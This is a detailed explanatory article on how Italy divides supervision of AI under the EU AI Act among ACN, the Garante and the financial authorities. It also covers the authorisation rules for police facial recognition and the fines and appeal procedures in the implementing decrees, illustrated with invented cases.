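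Article 17 gives the three authorities the powers they need for these systems. Under Article 9, ACN supervises the other AI systems that financial institutions sell or use, in cooperation with the financial authorities.

### One bank, three systems

Suppose the Verona bank has developed its own credit scorer, which uses income and account movements to estimate whether a person will repay a loan. The Bank of Italy supervises the scorer because it falls under point 5(b) and the Verona bank uses it to provide a financial service. The Verona bank is both provider and deployer, so the Bank of Italy can examine how the Verona bank built the scorer and how its loan officers use it.

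The bank also runs a chatbot under its own name that answers questions about cards and fees. The chatbot is not high-risk, so ACN supervises it under the AI Act and cooperates with the Bank of Italy. The bank's main duty, which has applied since August 2026, is to make sure customers know they are talking to a machine. If the chatbot gave a customer the wrong fee, the Bank of Italy could still act under banking law, because the decree leaves its existing powers intact. If the bank extended the chatbot to assess whether a customer could afford a loan, that function would fall under point 5(b), and the Bank of Italy would supervise it under the AI Act instead of ACN.

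For recruitment, the bank buys the Turin firm's high-risk program, which ACN still supervises because hiring staff is not a financial service. Article 9 of the draft, *Schema di decreto legislativo*, requires ACN and the financial authorities to cooperate on all systems outside Article 74(6), which would include the hiring program. The explanatory report differs slightly, describing the rule as one for systems that are not high-risk, which would exclude the hiring program. Only the article, which is worded more broadly, has legal force.

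If the bank bought its credit-scoring software too, ACN would supervise the seller and the Bank of Italy would supervise the bank. This is because the seller is a software company, and according to the Italian Senate, the financial authorities can use their powers only against financial institutions. If poor training data led the software to score young applicants too low, the Bank of Italy could stop the bank from using it, but would depend on ACN to make the seller correct it for every other customer.

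### Whether CONSOB has anything to supervise

CONSOB oversees investment advice, portfolio management and securities trading, and Annex III lists none of them. An automated adviser that recommends funds to savers is therefore not high-risk. CONSOB can apply investment law to the firm that runs it, but ACN oversees the adviser's compliance with the AI Act.

Margin lending is a possible exception. An investment firm may lend a client money to buy shares and use AI to estimate whether the client will repay. The estimate falls under point 5(b), but the investment law treats the loan as an ancillary investment service, so CONSOB could claim authority over the system under the wording of Article 5. However, the explanatory report assigns the systems in point 5(b) to the Bank of Italy without exception, and Article 5 mentions the granting of loans in the Bank of Italy's part of the list. The Bank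 of Italy therefore has the stronger claim, and CONSOB probably has no listed system of its own for now.

A change to Annex III could alter this. The Commission reviews the list every year, and Article 7 of the AI Act lets it add uses within the eight existing fields if they are at least as risky as those already listed. Automated investment advice would fit the fifth field only if it counted as an essential private service, which is debatable because many people never invest. To add a new field, the European Parliament and the member states would have to amend the Act. Italy would not need to amend the decree in either case. Its Article 5 divides the work by type of service, so CONSOB would become responsible for a new high-risk system in investment services as soon as the EU rules applied to it.

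Gian Luca Trequattrini, deputy director general of the Bank of Italy, called for closer attention to automated advice at an event at the Chamber of Deputies on 12 November 2026. He said that AI and automated advice could sharply change how firms distribute financial products, and that control systems had to grow accordingly (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Bankitalia*). He added that technology does not replace the adviser's professional judgement or responsibility for a recommendation. He did not propose classing automated advice as high-risk.

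### Who counts as a financial institution

The AI Act refers to financial institutions that EU financial services law regulates, but it doesn't define them. Article 1 of the draft fills the gap with a long list. It includes:

- Italian banks, and banks from other EU countries that have a branch in Italy;
- investment firms and fund managers;
- non-bank lenders on the Bank of Italy's register, payment institutions and electronic money institutions;
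- the national postal company, Poste Italiane, for its banking business;
- crowdfunding platforms, authorised crypto-asset firms and trading venues;
- insurers, reinsurers and insurance intermediaries.

The same software can have different supervisors depending on whether the company using it is on the list. Point 5(b) applies to anyone who scores individuals, including a phone company that checks whether a customer can afford a handset in instalments. A phone company is not on the list, so ACN would supervise its scorer, while the Bank of Italy would supervise the same scorer in the Verona bank. The list includes insurance brokers but not loan brokers. It also omits the companies that compile credit histories and sell scores to lenders, although one of their models may affect far more borrowers than any one bank's.

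The draft's definition covers a bank from another EU country only if it has an Italian branch, but such a bank can lend to Italians online without one. ACN would then supervise the bank's credit-scoring system, whereas Article 74(6) of the AI Act assigns that role to a financial supervisor for any regulated financial institution.

### What the financial authorities can do

According to the Senato della Repubblica, Article 17 gives the three authorities the same supervisory and inspection powers over high-risk systems in finance as ACN has over other systems. They can therefore demand the Verona bank's training data or check a test the bank runs in real-world conditions. They must also sign an agreement with the Guardia di Finanza to exchange information about economic and financial offences.

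The Bank of Italy, CONSOB and IVASS have more freedom than ACN to write their own procedures. Each may adopt provisions implementing the decree within its own field, to regulate how it uses its powers and to take account of guidance on the AI Act. ACN needs a regulation from the prime minister that sets out how it inspects. The difference probably reflects the three authorities' independence from the government, which would be hard to reconcile with a prime minister's regulation on how the Bank of Italy inspects banks.

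The provisions are optional, and the explanatory report mentions no deadline for them. IVASS could, for example, specify which documents the Trieste insurer must keep ready about its pricing model. Under Article 11, the authorities can also publish guidance on the rules.

### Sharing information with ACN

Article 7 of *Schema di decreto legislativo* requires AgID and all the market surveillance authorities, including the three financial ones, to sign agreements with one another. The agreements must ensure that they share relevant data promptly and completely, and set up a rapid response to serious incidents. ACN and the Bank of Italy would need both if the same purchased scoring system failed in several banks at once. For the systems that ACN supervises inside financial institutions, such as the Verona bank's chatbot, Article 9 requires cooperation but lets the authorities decide whether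 to sign a separate agreement.

Article 9 also requires the market surveillance authorities to exchange information with the bodies that supervise financial institutions under sector law, whenever the information is or might be relevant to the other. The explanatory report says this rule extends to European authorities, so it provides a second channel to the ECB.

Another paragraph of Article 9 requires the financial authorities, when using their supervisory powers, to cooperate with the Garante on systems that are not high-risk and that serve policing, border control or justice. But according to the explanatory report, the financial authorities are competent only for high-risk systems in finance, so it is hard to think of a case where the paragraph would matter.

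### Reactions to the division

The financial authorities and the industry appear to have said little in public about who supervises what. The most direct comment comes from Alessandro Ferrari, a lawyer at DLA Piper, who analysed the draft in June 2026 for the website Diritto Bancario. Ferrari warned regulated companies that AI compliance would involve more than privacy or internal policy, because they might have to deal with ACN, AgID, the Garante, the Bank of Italy, IVASS and CONSOB, depending on the case. Ferrari thinks companies should be ready to show how they classify, document and monitor each system. For the Verona bank, classification comes first because it also determines which authority will ask for the documents.

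Official statements have been more general. *L'intelligenza artificiale nei mercati finanziari italiani*, which the OECD published with the Bank of Italy in April 2026, before the cabinet approved the draft, sets out regulatory and supervisory measures to encourage wider use of AI in Italian finance while managing the risks. On 1 December the economy minister, Giancarlo Giorgetti, said AI was no "magic formula" in a sector where decisions affect savings and credit, and listed a clear allocation of responsibilities among the conditions for innovation (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Banche*).

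## AI used by police, border authorities and courts

The AI Act gave Italy much less choice over who supervises AI used by the police than over who supervises AI in banks. For high-risk systems in policing, border control, justice and elections, Article 74(8) requires an authority that meets the independence standards of data protection law. Italy chose the Garante, its data protection authority. Studio Cataldi confirms that the published decree gives the Garante this role, but the details below come from the draft.

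The police also need a national law before they can use live facial recognition in public places. Decree 160/2026 is that law.

### What the Garante supervises

Article 74(8) of the AI Act covers all the systems in three Annex III fields: law enforcement (point 6), migration, asylum and border control (point 7), and justice and democratic processes (point 8). It also covers the biometric systems in point 1, but only when they are used for one of those purposes. Point 1 includes systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive characteristics or infer their emotions.

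The invented cases in the table show where the Garante's competence ends.

| Use of AI | Supervisor under the AI Act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Police compare a suspect's face with camera footage | Garante | Point 1, for law enforcement |
| Detectives use a program to assess how reliable a piece of evidence is | Garante | Point 6 |
| An immigration office uses a program to help examine asylum applications | Garante | Point 7 |
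| A judge uses a program that suggests how the law applies to a case | Garante | Point 8 |
| A consultancy sells a system designed to sway voters in a referendum | Garante | Point 8, although no public office is involved |
| A shopping centre uses cameras to recognise banned customers | ACN | Point 1, but not for law enforcement |
| Police use a program to transcribe interviews | ACN, in cooperation with the Garante | Not high-risk |

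In the shopping centre, the Garante could still act under data protection law, and probably would, because the decree leaves its older powers intact.

How a provider classifies its own AI system can change which authority supervises it. If a company classified its program for detectives as not high-risk because it only performs a narrow procedural task, ACN would supervise it instead of the Garante. Tools that profile individuals can't be exempted this way, so they should stay with the Garante.

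It is less clear which authority would enforce the AI Act's bans against a police force. The draft gives the Garante authority over high-risk systems only and makes ACN the general authority. Police use of live facial recognition is high-risk when lawful and banned otherwise, so both authorities could claim jurisdiction.

The Garante can examine a program used in the courts but can't interfere with a judge's decision, because Article 74(8) protects the independence of judges acting in their judicial capacity. Law 132/2025 also reserves every decision on the facts, the evidence and the interpretation of the law for the judge. Programs used only for administrative work, such as allocating courtrooms, are not high-risk.

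### Why the AI Act requires an independent authority

A police force is part of the state, so an authority that takes instructions from the government would be checking the government's own work. Article 74(8) of the AI Act therefore requires member states to appoint either their data protection authority or another body that meets the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of Directive 2016/680, the EU's data protection law for police and criminal justice. Under those articles, the authority must act with "complete independence", and its members serve fixed terms and may not take instructions from anyone.

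The Garante meets these conditions. Parliament elects its four members for a single seven-year term, and it already monitors police databases under Legislative Decree 51 of 2018, which implements the directive.

The AI Act also gives the Garante access to information the public can't see. Police and border systems appear in a restricted section of the EU database, which only the Commission and the authorities under Article 74(8) can open. If a police force develops its own system, the technical documentation stays on police premises, and the Garante's inspectors need security clearance to read it.

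Most of this work will begin in December 2027, when the duties on high-risk systems in Annex III take effect. Systems for public authorities that are already on the market by then have until August 2030 to comply.

### The Garante's opinion on the draft

Garante Privacy gave a favourable opinion on the draft on 14 July 2026, subject to four conditions. It found the draft broadly consistent with the AI Act and with Parliament's mandate, and accepted the draft's description of the Garante's powers under Article 74(8).

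| Subject | Problem in the draft | What the Garante asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines (Article 11) | AgID, ACN and the financial authorities can issue them, but not the Garante | The same power in its own field |
| Fines (Article 24) | No explicit reference to the Garante's own procedure | A reference to Article 166 of Italy's privacy code, including its rule on where the money goes |
| Certification | No rule on who is liable for the Garante's assessments | A choice among the options in Article 31(9) of the AI Act |
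| Sandbox (Article 26) | No role for the Garante | A role in projects that use personal data, as Article 57(10) of the AI Act requires |

The condition on certification concerns an unusual rule in the AI Act. When the police or immigration authorities plan to use a biometric system that needs an outside assessment, the authority that supervises the system also acts as its notified body. The Garante would therefore certify the system and later inspect it. If the system failed, the Garante might have to investigate its own certificate. Other notified bodies must carry liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability or is itself responsible for the assessment. The Garante wanted the decree to specify which of these arrangements applied to it.

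The Garante also suggested, though not as a condition, that the government consider extending the ban on fully automated decisions at work to assessments of employees that could significantly affect their jobs.

The draft's final article rules out new costs for the state. Garante Privacy said its current funding was insufficient for its many tasks, including the new ones under Article 74(8), and called for a general review of its budget.

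The opinion was not binding, and it is unclear whether the published decree meets the four conditions. The final text clarifies the Garante's powers, which could include the power to issue guidelines, but the government's summary does not mention guidelines, liability or the Garante's procedure for fines. It also does not list a role for the Garante in the sandbox among the changes.

### The dispute over ACN and AgID

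For all other systems, Italy relies mainly on two government agencies, ACN and AgID. The prime minister appoints and can dismiss the head of ACN, and the prime minister or a delegated minister supervises AgID. Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". Critics doubt that agencies so close to the government can do so.

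In March 2024, before Italy had an AI law, the Garante wrote to Parliament and the government to propose itself as the national AI authority. It cited its independence and its experience with automated decisions. It also noted that the AI Act is based partly on Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which requires independent authorities to monitor compliance with data protection rules.

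In its November 2024 comments on the bill that became Law 132/2025, the European Commission reminded Italy that the authorities supervising AI used in policing, migration, justice and democratic processes must be as independent as Directive 2016/680 requires. The decree addresses this point by assigning those systems to the Garante. The Garante's July 2026 opinion does not revisit the wider question of whether ACN and AgID are independent enough.

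The government defends its choice mainly by citing expertise. The explanatory report in Senato della Repubblica's *Atto del Governo n. 421* (2026) justifies the separate roles of the Garante and the financial authorities by their specific expertise and does not mention independence. By the same reasoning, ACN should supervise the rest because it already employs computer security specialists. While Parliament was debating the AI law, Alessio Butti, the undersecretary for technological innovation, also defended using existing agencies.

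The wording of the AI Act supports the government to some extent. Regulation 2019/1020 uses almost the same words for market surveillance authorities in general, which in Italy include ministries. The standard for data protection authorities is stricter. In 2010 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Germany had breached it merely by placing some data protection authorities under state supervision. If the EU's lawmakers had wanted that standard for every AI authority, they would not have needed a special rule in Article 74(8).

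Even if the arrangement is lawful, ACN would have a conflict of interest when the government uses AI. For example, if a ministry used a program to decide who qualifies for a welfare benefit, the program would be high-risk under point 5 of Annex III, and ACN would supervise it. To stop its use, an agency whose head depends on the prime minister would have to give an order to a minister. The prime minister will also issue the regulation on how ACN conducts inspections. The critics have a stronger argument about ACN's supervision of government AI than about its supervision of private companies.

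### When the police may use live facial recognition

Facial recognition software turns a face into a series of numbers based on features such as the distance between the eyes, then compares them with the numbers for faces in a database. Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026) explains that the software calculates how similar two faces are and lists candidates, each with a percentage, rather than recognising anyone, so the best match can still be the wrong person.

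Article 5 of the AI Act bans the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. They may use it to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent a terrorist attack or a serious threat to life or safety, and to look for suspects in serious crimes. Each exception applies only in countries that choose to adopt it in national law.

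Italy adopted all three in Decree 160/2026, dated 9 September and published on 15 September. The decree has 22 articles, and its remaining provisions create new crimes and help people claim damages for harm caused by AI. NT+ Diritto's report on the published text confirms that the police need authorisation from the judicial authority and may not build biometric databases by indiscriminately collecting data from the web. The details below come from the June draft, parts of which the cabinet changed in August.

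The draft sets out two procedures, according to the explanatory report in Senato della Repubblica's *Atto del Governo n. 418* (2026).

| | Preventing a threat or finding someone (Article 8) | Investigating a crime (new Article 359-ter of the code of criminal procedure) |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Preventing a terrorist attack or a specific, serious threat to life or safety; finding missing people and victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation | Identifying or locating suspects and fugitives in serious crimes; finding victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation |
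| Who asks | The provincial police chief (questore), a provincial commander of the Carabinieri or the Guardia di Finanza, or the head of certain central services | The public prosecutor |
| Who decides | The public prosecutor in the district's main city | The judge for preliminary investigations |
| Maximum period | 15 days, renewable | 15 days, renewable |
| Urgent cases | Police notify the prosecutor, start at once and request authorisation within 24 hours; the prosecutor has another 24 hours to decide | Police can start at once and have 12 hours to send the request to the prosecutor, who has 24 hours to ask the judge; the judge decides within 48 hours |

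A crime counts as serious for the second procedure if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years and appears in Annex II of the AI Act, which includes terrorism, murder and armed robbery.

The time limits in that procedure may conflict with the AI Act, which requires a request for authorisation within 24 hours of starting. If the 12-hour and 24-hour periods run one after the other, the request could reach the judge as late as 36 hours after the start.

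### A prosecutor or a judge?

The prosecutor's role in preventive searches is the most disputed part of these rules. Il Post notes that in other areas of criminal procedure a judge gives this kind of authorisation, because the prosecutor represents one side of the case. The Court of Justice similarly ruled in 2021, in an Estonian case about telephone data, that a prosecutor who directs an investigation and may later bring the charges is not independent enough to authorise access to the data.

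Some arguments also support the government's position. Italian prosecutors are magistrates, independent of the government, and they already authorise the preventive interception of communications. When the police are looking for a missing person, there may be no investigation and no accused. That last argument is weaker for a terrorist threat, because the same prosecutor's office may be prosecuting the suspects a few days later.

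The draft reduces this risk by applying the rules on preventive interception to the results. The police can use the results to guide an investigation but can't present them as evidence in a trial.

After the cabinet's final approval on 4 August, il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) reported a double check by prosecutor and judge. This may not require both to approve every search, since the draft already divided the work between them. The deputy justice minister, Francesco Paolo Sisto, said control would be divided between the two but didn't explain how. Il Post cites a report in Il Sole 24 Ore that the authorisation procedure had not changed.

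### Safeguards

The draft adds several safeguards to the authorisation:

- The police must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using a system.
- They may compare faces only with a database suited to the purpose, drawn from existing police files or from lawfully acquired images.
- They must record every use in logs that nobody can alter, and keep the logs for five years.
- They must notify the Garante after each use, though they can group similar uses in one notice. A magistrate can delay the notice for up to three months, and extend the delay once.

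The interior minister, who is responsible for the police, must also set minimum accuracy standards by decree and specify how the police will monitor the systems for bias. The minister must consult the Garante and the two AI agencies but makes the final decision on the accuracy standards.

Other rules apply to all police AI. Article 3 of the Camera dei Deputati's *Atto del Governo n. 418* (2026) requires a qualified person to review a system's results before the police use them in any measure that affects someone's legal position. The police must document the review. Article 7 allows the police to label and sort lawfully acquired biometric data, but not to infer characteristics such as religion, political opinions or sexual orientation.

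### An invented search in Genoa

The questore can use the procedure in Article 8 when a person is missing, even if nobody suspects a crime. This would apply, for example, if a man with dementia left his care home and went missing.

At noon the questore sends the prosecutor in Genoa a reasoned request to use live facial recognition for three days at the two main railway stations and the ferry terminal. The request names the man as the only person to look for. The prosecutor approves it that afternoon in a written decree that specifies the purpose, period, area and the man's identity.

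The police create a database for this search containing the man's identity card photograph and two pictures from his family. The system compares the face of everyone who passes the cameras with those images. On Tuesday morning it reports a possible match at Brignole station. An officer compares the footage with the photographs, records the review and sends a patrol, which finds the man on a platform.

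The police now have no reason to continue, so they switch the system off. They must delete the database when the authorisation expires, according to Sisto's account in Il Post of the final text. The logs, which are the only way to check later whether the police searched for anyone else, remain for five years. Once the prosecutor agrees, the police notify the Garante, leaving out sensitive operational details.

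Thousands of other travellers passed the cameras. Senato della Repubblica mentions no special time limit for their data and refers to the general rules on how long the police may keep personal data. A strict reading of necessity would require the system to delete each traveller's facial data as soon as it failed to match.

If the man had disappeared at night in freezing weather, the police could have told the prosecutor by telephone and started at once, with 24 hours to request authorisation. If the prosecutor had refused, they would have had to stop, delete the data and the results, and not use what they had found.

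### Recording the faces of a crowd

Article 10 of the draft allows the police to add facial recognition software to existing camera systems where public order requires it. They may activate it only after someone has committed or attempted a crime, and only to identify people they already suspect on the basis of images and other objective evidence.

This procedure needs no prior authorisation from a magistrate, and a police officer takes responsibility for it. The AI Act normally requires authorisation within 48 hours for searches of recorded footage. The draft relies on the Act's exception for the first identification of a potential suspect on the basis of objective facts.

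The third paragraph caused the most concern. At places and events with particular public order needs, such as football stadiums, the system could record the biometric data of everyone who entered, along with their names and, where available, seat numbers. If someone threw a flare, for example, the police could compare the suspect's face with the recorded data. The system would delete the data after seven days.

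Padella (2026), in *AI Act all'italiana*, criticised the creation of facial databases of everyone at public events and warned that ambiguous exceptions and weak controls could make the European guarantees meaningless. The system would collect biometric data in advance from thousands of people who are not suspected of anything, even if, as the government could answer, the draft bans generalised identification and the software stays off until a crime occurs.

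The Garante also asked for more protection in its separate opinion on this draft (Dosi, 2026, *AI Act, il Garante Privacy interviene sui decreti attuativi*). The dispute then reached the governing coalition. *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto* (Vinciguerra, 2026) describes a warning from Brussels and a week of friction between Fratelli d'Italia and Forza Italia before the cabinet agreed on a compromise. The compromise kept the basic rules on facial recognition but ruled out permanent biometric archives and strengthened the Garante's role.

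The cabinet also changed the paragraph on crowds, according to an ANSA report cited by Il Post. The published decree still has rules on video surveillance at crowded places and events, but it is unclear how far they limit the recording of everyone who enters. The seven-day limit was already in the June draft, although newspapers listed it among the new guarantees in August.

Another concern is how private companies could use the data. The draft lets the police develop AI with universities and businesses, but prohibits sharing sensitive operational data and gives the police ownership of any model trained on it. A memorandum submitted to a parliamentary committee, in the files of the Camera dei Deputati (2026), recommended more explicit rules on access, subcontractors and deletion. It also proposed a ban on using police or biometric data in models intended for other uses, because deleting a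 database does not remove what a model has learned from it.

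## A company that breaks the rules: orders, fines and the cost of enforcement

An authority that finds an unlawful AI system can order the company to correct it or take it off the market. If such orders were the only consequence, a company could ignore the rules until an inspector arrived. The decree therefore also provides for fines and, for minor breaches, milder sanctions.

ACN will probably impose most of the fines. The financial authorities and the Garante can also impose fines in their own fields, while AgID can fine notified bodies and punish the supply of false information in its procedures.

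The rules described here come from Articles 19 to 25 of the draft, *Schema di decreto legislativo*, so the amounts in the published decree may differ. The government's summary of its final changes does not mention fines, but it refers to the Digital Omnibus, which extends some rules for small firms to larger ones and could affect the maximum fines.

### The maximum fines

Each maximum fine is either a fixed amount or a percentage of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year. The higher of the two applies, except to small firms.

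| Breach | AI Act articles | Maximum in the draft | Maximum in Article 99 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 5 | €35 million or 7% | €35 million or 7% |
| Duties of providers of high-risk systems | 16 | €15 million or 3% | €15 million or 3% |
| Reporting of serious incidents; wrongly classified systems | 73, 80 | €15 million or 3% | No specific amount |
| Duties of foreign providers' authorised representatives | 22 | €12 million or 2% | €15 million or 3% |
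| Duties of importers | 23 | €10 million or 2% | €15 million or 3% |
| Duties of distributors | 24 | €7 million or 1% | €15 million or 3% |
| Duties of deployers | 26 | €1 million or 0.5% | €15 million or 3% |
| Deployers' assessment of effects on rights; explanation of decisions | 27, 86 | €1 million or 0.5% | No specific amount |
| Duties of notified bodies | 31, 33, 34 | €3 million or 1.5% | €15 million or 3% |
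| Transparency about chatbots, deepfakes and AI-generated content | 50 | €5 million or 1.5% | €15 million or 3% |
| False or incomplete information to authorities or notified bodies | – | €7.5 million or 1% | €7.5 million or 1% |

These fines apply unless the act is a crime, and Decree 160/2026 has introduced criminal sanctions for some uses of AI (Fragala, *Italy's AI framework*).

The draft keeps the AI Act's maximum fines for banned practices, breaches of providers' duties and false information, and lowers them for everyone else the Act lists. Deployers get the largest reduction, to a fixed amount one fifteenth of the EU figure. According to the Senato della Repubblica, the scale reflects the nature and gravity of each breach. A provider controls the design of a system and can harm every customer at once, but a large employer that let the Turin firm's program reject thousands of applicants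 without human oversight would be breaking only a deployer's duty, and so would face the lower maximum.

Italy's lower maximums may also conflict with the AI Act, under which these breaches "shall be subject to" fines of "up to" €15 million or 3%. This could mean that member states may set lower maximums, which fits the freedom that Article 99 leaves them. It could also mean that every national authority must be able to impose fines up to the full amount, which would stop companies from choosing the country with the lowest fines. Italy's maximums would then be too low. Only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the question.

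Under the draft, a deployer faces a fine of up to €7.5 million for giving ACN false information, but only up to €1 million for breaching its own duties. It therefore has a good reason to answer ACN's questions truthfully, even if it has breached those duties.

### Why company size matters so much

For small and medium-sized firms, Article 99(6) of the AI Act applies the lower of the two figures instead of the higher. The draft adopts this rule and explicitly extends it to micro-enterprises and innovative start-ups. The table compares three invented companies: a group with a turnover of €2 billion, a company with €100 million that is too big to count as medium-sized, and a small firm with €4 million.

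| Breach | Group, €2 billion | Company, €100 million | Small firm, €4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | €140 million | €35 million | €280,000 |
| Provider's duties | €60 million | €15 million | €120,000 |
| Transparency | €30 million | €5 million | €60,000 |
| False information | €20 million | €7.5 million | €40,000 |
| Deployer's duties | €10 million | €1 million | €20,000 |

For a banned practice, the group and the small firm both face a maximum fine of 7% of turnover. The company in the middle could be fined 35% of its turnover, because the fixed amount is higher than the percentage for any company with a turnover below €500 million.

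The maximum fine rises sharply when a company outgrows the medium-sized category. Under the EU's definition, a medium-sized firm has fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of no more than €50 million or a balance sheet of no more than €43 million. A medium-sized firm with a turnover of €50 million would face a fine of at most €3.5 million for a banned practice. If it grew past the limits, the maximum would rise to €35 million.

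The EU has tried to soften this effect. Commissione europea's *Proposta Digital Omnibus* (2025) included special consideration for small mid-caps when penalties are applied. These are companies that have outgrown the medium-sized category but have fewer than 750 employees. The final regulation (Gazzetta ufficiale dell'Unione europea, 2026) extends the AI Act's measures for small firms to small mid-caps "where appropriate". If this includes Article 99(6), the maximum for the company with €100 million would fall from €35 million to €7 million, provided it had fewer than 750 employees. The June draft doesn't mention small mid-caps, but an Italian decree could not remove a limit set by an EU regulation.

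It is also unclear whose turnover counts when a company belongs to a group. The AI Act refers to the turnover of the "undertaking" without defining the word. In EU competition law an undertaking can include a whole group, and in February 2025 the Court of Justice applied that meaning to GDPR fines. But Article 23 of the draft refers to the turnover shown in the latest approved accounts of "the company or body".

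Suppose the €2 billion group broke a ban through an Italian subsidiary with a turnover of €50 million. The maximum fine would be €140 million if based on the group's turnover, or the fixed €35 million if based on the subsidiary's. ACN would have a strong argument for the higher figure, because the AI Act prevails over a national definition, but the group would certainly contest it.

### Individuals and public bodies

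The draft halves the maximum fine for an individual who has duties under the AI Act, such as a freelance developer who sells a program under his own name. The Senato della Repubblica explains that this is because individuals have less money than companies. It adds that managers and shareholders are not personally fined for their company's breaches.

A freelancer can also be a micro-enterprise, and the draft does not explain how the two reductions combine. If both apply, a developer with a turnover of €200,000 who sold a banned system would face a fine of at most €7,000 (half of 7% of turnover), which might be less than the profit from a single contract.

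Article 99(8) of the AI Act requires each member state to set rules on how far its authorities can fine public bodies. Article 23 of the draft contains no such rule. This omission matters because public bodies will be among the main users of high-risk systems, in hospitals, schools and welfare offices.

If the Bologna hospital is public and uses the Turin program without competent oversight, ACN could argue that the ordinary maximum of €1 million applies. The draft lets the authorities fine all operators, and the AI Act's definition of a deployer includes public authorities. The hospital could reply that the AI Act requires an express decision to fine public bodies, which Italy has not made. ACN's position seems stronger, since the Garante already fines public bodies for privacy breaches. However, an order to correct the problem would often make more sense than a fine, which moves money from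 one part of the state to another and whose cost patients may bear.

### How an authority sets the amount

The figures above are only maximums, and the draft sets no minimum. To decide on a fine within the range, an authority considers the factors in Article 99(7) of the AI Act. They include:

- the gravity, duration and consequences of the breach, and how many people it affected;
- whether the company acted intentionally or negligently, and what precautions it had taken;
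- what it gained from the breach;
- whether it reported the breach itself, cooperated and limited the harm;
- its size and market share;
- any fines that other authorities have already imposed for the same conduct.

The draft adds its own factor for setting fines: whether the breached duty is substantive or formal. A provider that forgot the CE marking on a sound product should therefore pay less than one that trained its system on poor data.

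Suppose the Turin firm has a turnover of €4 million and its program infers candidates' emotions from video interviews, which is banned. The maximum fine is €280,000. If the firm had misunderstood the ban, switched the function off as soon as a customer complained and informed ACN, it could expect a fine far below that. If it had known about the ban and hidden the function from inspectors, it could expect a fine close to the maximum, and a separate fine for misleading the inspectors.

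The Garante could also fine the firm under the GDPR, because facial expressions in a job interview are personal data. ACN would then have to take that fine into account when setting its own, but neither the AI Act nor the draft requires ACN to deduct the full amount.

These factors leave ACN a lot of discretion. Europe's data protection authorities share guidelines that set a starting amount for a GDPR fine based on the type of breach and the company's turnover. The draft contains no comparable method, so companies will struggle to predict what a breach will cost until ACN has decided several cases.

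### Sanctions for minor breaches

Article 22 lets an authority choose a milder sanction instead of a fine when a breach has caused little harm or danger. If the breach is still going on, the authority can order the company to end it and not repeat it, and can specify what to do and by when. If the breach has ended, the authority can issue a public statement that names the company and describes what it did.

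A hypothetical hotel chain in Rimini, with a turnover of €4 million, uses a booking chatbot that doesn't tell guests they are talking to a machine. ACN could order the chain to add a notice within two weeks. If the chain added the notice before ACN finished its investigation, ACN could publish a statement instead. The statement might be worse than a small fine for a business that depends on its reputation.

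If the chain ignored the order, ACN would fine it for the original breach and could increase the fine by up to a third, within the maximum in Article 23. A €30,000 fine could rise to €40,000, but a €54,000 fine could rise only to €60,000, the maximum for a firm of the chain's size, instead of €72,000. The possible increase is therefore a weaker deterrent for the most serious breaches, though these should not have led to a milder sanction in the first place.

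Unlike an order under Article 22, ACN's corrective measures, such as withdrawing a dangerous system from sale, do not rule out a fine.

### From the charge to the appeal

An authority must first notify the company of the charges, and can then impose a sanction in a decision that gives its reasons. AgID sets out its detailed procedure in its own regulation, ACN follows the sanctions regulation provided for by its founding law, and the Bank of Italy, CONSOB and IVASS use the procedures they already apply to banks, investment firms and insurers.

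Where these rules leave a gap, Article 24 of the draft applies Law 689 of 1981, the general statute on administrative penalties. Under that law, an authority has 90 days from establishing a breach to notify a company in Italy of the charges. The company then has 30 days to send its defence and ask for a hearing. The authority loses the power to collect a fine five years after the breach, unless it has interrupted that period, for example by notifying the charges.

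The draft excludes one article of Law 689, Article 16, which normally lets an offender close a case within 60 days by paying a third of the maximum fine, or twice the minimum if that is less. Without this exclusion, a large group could have paid to close a serious case before ACN had decided anything. The exclusion also means that a small firm can't pay early to settle its case and be certain of the outcome.

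After imposing a fine, the authority must publish an extract of the decision on its website without delay. It leaves out the company's name in three situations:

- publishing personal data would be disproportionate to the breach;
- publication could create a cybersecurity risk or harm a criminal investigation;
- publication would cause the parties disproportionate harm, if the authority can determine that harm.

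The third exception will probably cause the most argument, because almost any company can claim that bad publicity hurts it more than the fine. If a company appeals, the authority adds a note about the appeal and, later, its outcome. So even a company that wins will have been named on the website throughout the case, unless an exception applied.

The draft does not name a court for appeals against ACN's fines. If Law 689 applies, a company in Italy has 30 days to appeal to the ordinary court, and must still pay unless the court suspends the fine. Appeals against corrective measures normally go to the administrative courts, so a company that received both a corrective measure and a fine might have to bring two cases. The Verona bank would challenge a fine from the Bank of Italy before the Court of Appeal in Rome, as it would any other sanction under banking law.

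ACN also reports all Italian fines under the AI Act to the European Commission every year. The other authorities must promptly tell ACN about each fine and any court case that follows.

### Breaches before 23 October 2026

Italy's rules on penalties came almost 15 months after the EU deadline of August 2025. An Italian authority almost certainly cannot use them to fine a company for what it did before they took effect.

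Law 689 rules out retroactive penalties, so ACN cannot fine a company for breaches committed before the Italian penalties took effect. The maximum fines in the AI Act do not change this, because no Italian law had yet given ACN the power to impose fines or set their amounts within the EU maximum.

EU case law also supports the companies. In 2004, the Court of Justice held in an Austrian case about counterfeit watches in transit that a national court could not impose criminal penalties that national law did not provide for, even though an EU regulation prohibited the conduct. That case concerned criminal law, but the Italian Constitutional Court has applied the ban on retroactive punishment to punitive administrative sanctions, which clearly include a fine of up to €35 million. The Commission could take action against Italy for missing the 2025 deadline, but the delay does not make earlier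 conduct punishable.

The consequences for the Turin firm depend on when it stopped inferring emotions:

| Invented case | Can ACN fine the firm under the decree? |
|---|---|
| The firm removed the function in September 2026 | No |
| The function was active from January to December 2026 | Yes, for the period from 23 October |
| The firm added the function in November 2026 | Yes |

In the second case, the firm could argue that ACN must ignore the earlier months when it assesses how long the breach lasted, because counting them would indirectly punish the firm for its conduct in those months.

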